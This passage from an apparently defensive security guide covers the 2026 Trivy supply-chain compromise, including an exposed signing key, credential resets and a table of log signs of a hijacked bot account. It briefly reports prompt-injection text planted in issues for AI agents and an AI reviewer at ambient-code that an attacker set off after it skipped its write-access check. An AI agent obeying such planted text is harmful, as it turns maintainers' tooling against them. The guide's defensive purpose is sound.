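Signing keys are easy to forget. Proulx reported on 20 March that Trivy's malicious release job had exposed a signing key in use since 2019, and that Aqua had not replaced it. The same job had access to Docker Hub credentials, so the attacker could have taken the ones used on 22 March from there, although no published account proves it. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) later announced that a full reset had invalidated all earlier credentials, and apologised for the project's response.

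BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) recommends making replacement credentials short-lived and giving each job only the secrets it needs.

Maintainers should also delete any hostile text they find, because an agent can still read the text of a closed issue. Of the 43 attacks in the hidden-text study, 34 were still intact on 10 November.

### Log signs of a misused bot account

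A bot usually repeats the same few actions, so unusual activity is easier to notice than hostile wording. BoostSecurity's monitoring flagged aqua-bot on 19 March because the account was deleting tags and publishing releases in quick succession.

| Sign | What happened at Trivy | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A branch name the bot never uses | In February, aqua-bot created branches named with robot and lobster emoji | Somebody is testing new automation |
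| Releases without workflow runs | aqua-bot published seven releases in under three minutes, and no workflow ran | A maintainer is restoring releases by hand |
| A deleted tag | aqua-bot deleted a tag eight minutes after the malicious release tag appeared | A release failed |
| A deleted discussion | aqua-bot removed the thread about the February attack | A maintainer is removing spam |
| Commit details that don't fit | Unsigned commits claimed to be years old but built on code from March 2026 | Somebody rewrote the project's history |
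| A step that takes far too long | A setup step ran for more than five minutes during the February attack | The network is slow |

Proulx warns that GitHub's public event data doesn't show when an existing tag is moved to different code. A project can record the SHA behind each release tag and regularly check that it hasn't changed. Somebody deleted the malicious release run during the cleanup at Trivy, so maintainers should also keep copies of important logs outside GitHub.

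A warning in a log is useful only if somebody receives it. When hackerbot-claw started the reviewer at ambient-code, the action logged a warning that it had skipped its check for write access. The job continued, and the maintainers learned of the attack only from the reviewer's comment.

Fernlog's formatting app opens one pull request a week, so the project's maintainers set an alert for anything else it does, such as creating a tag or a release. They also add two columns to their inventory, showing where to revoke each credential and which jobs will stop when they do. Before the next release, they practise revoking all the credentials in the disposable repository, where a mistake won't interrupt anyone's work.
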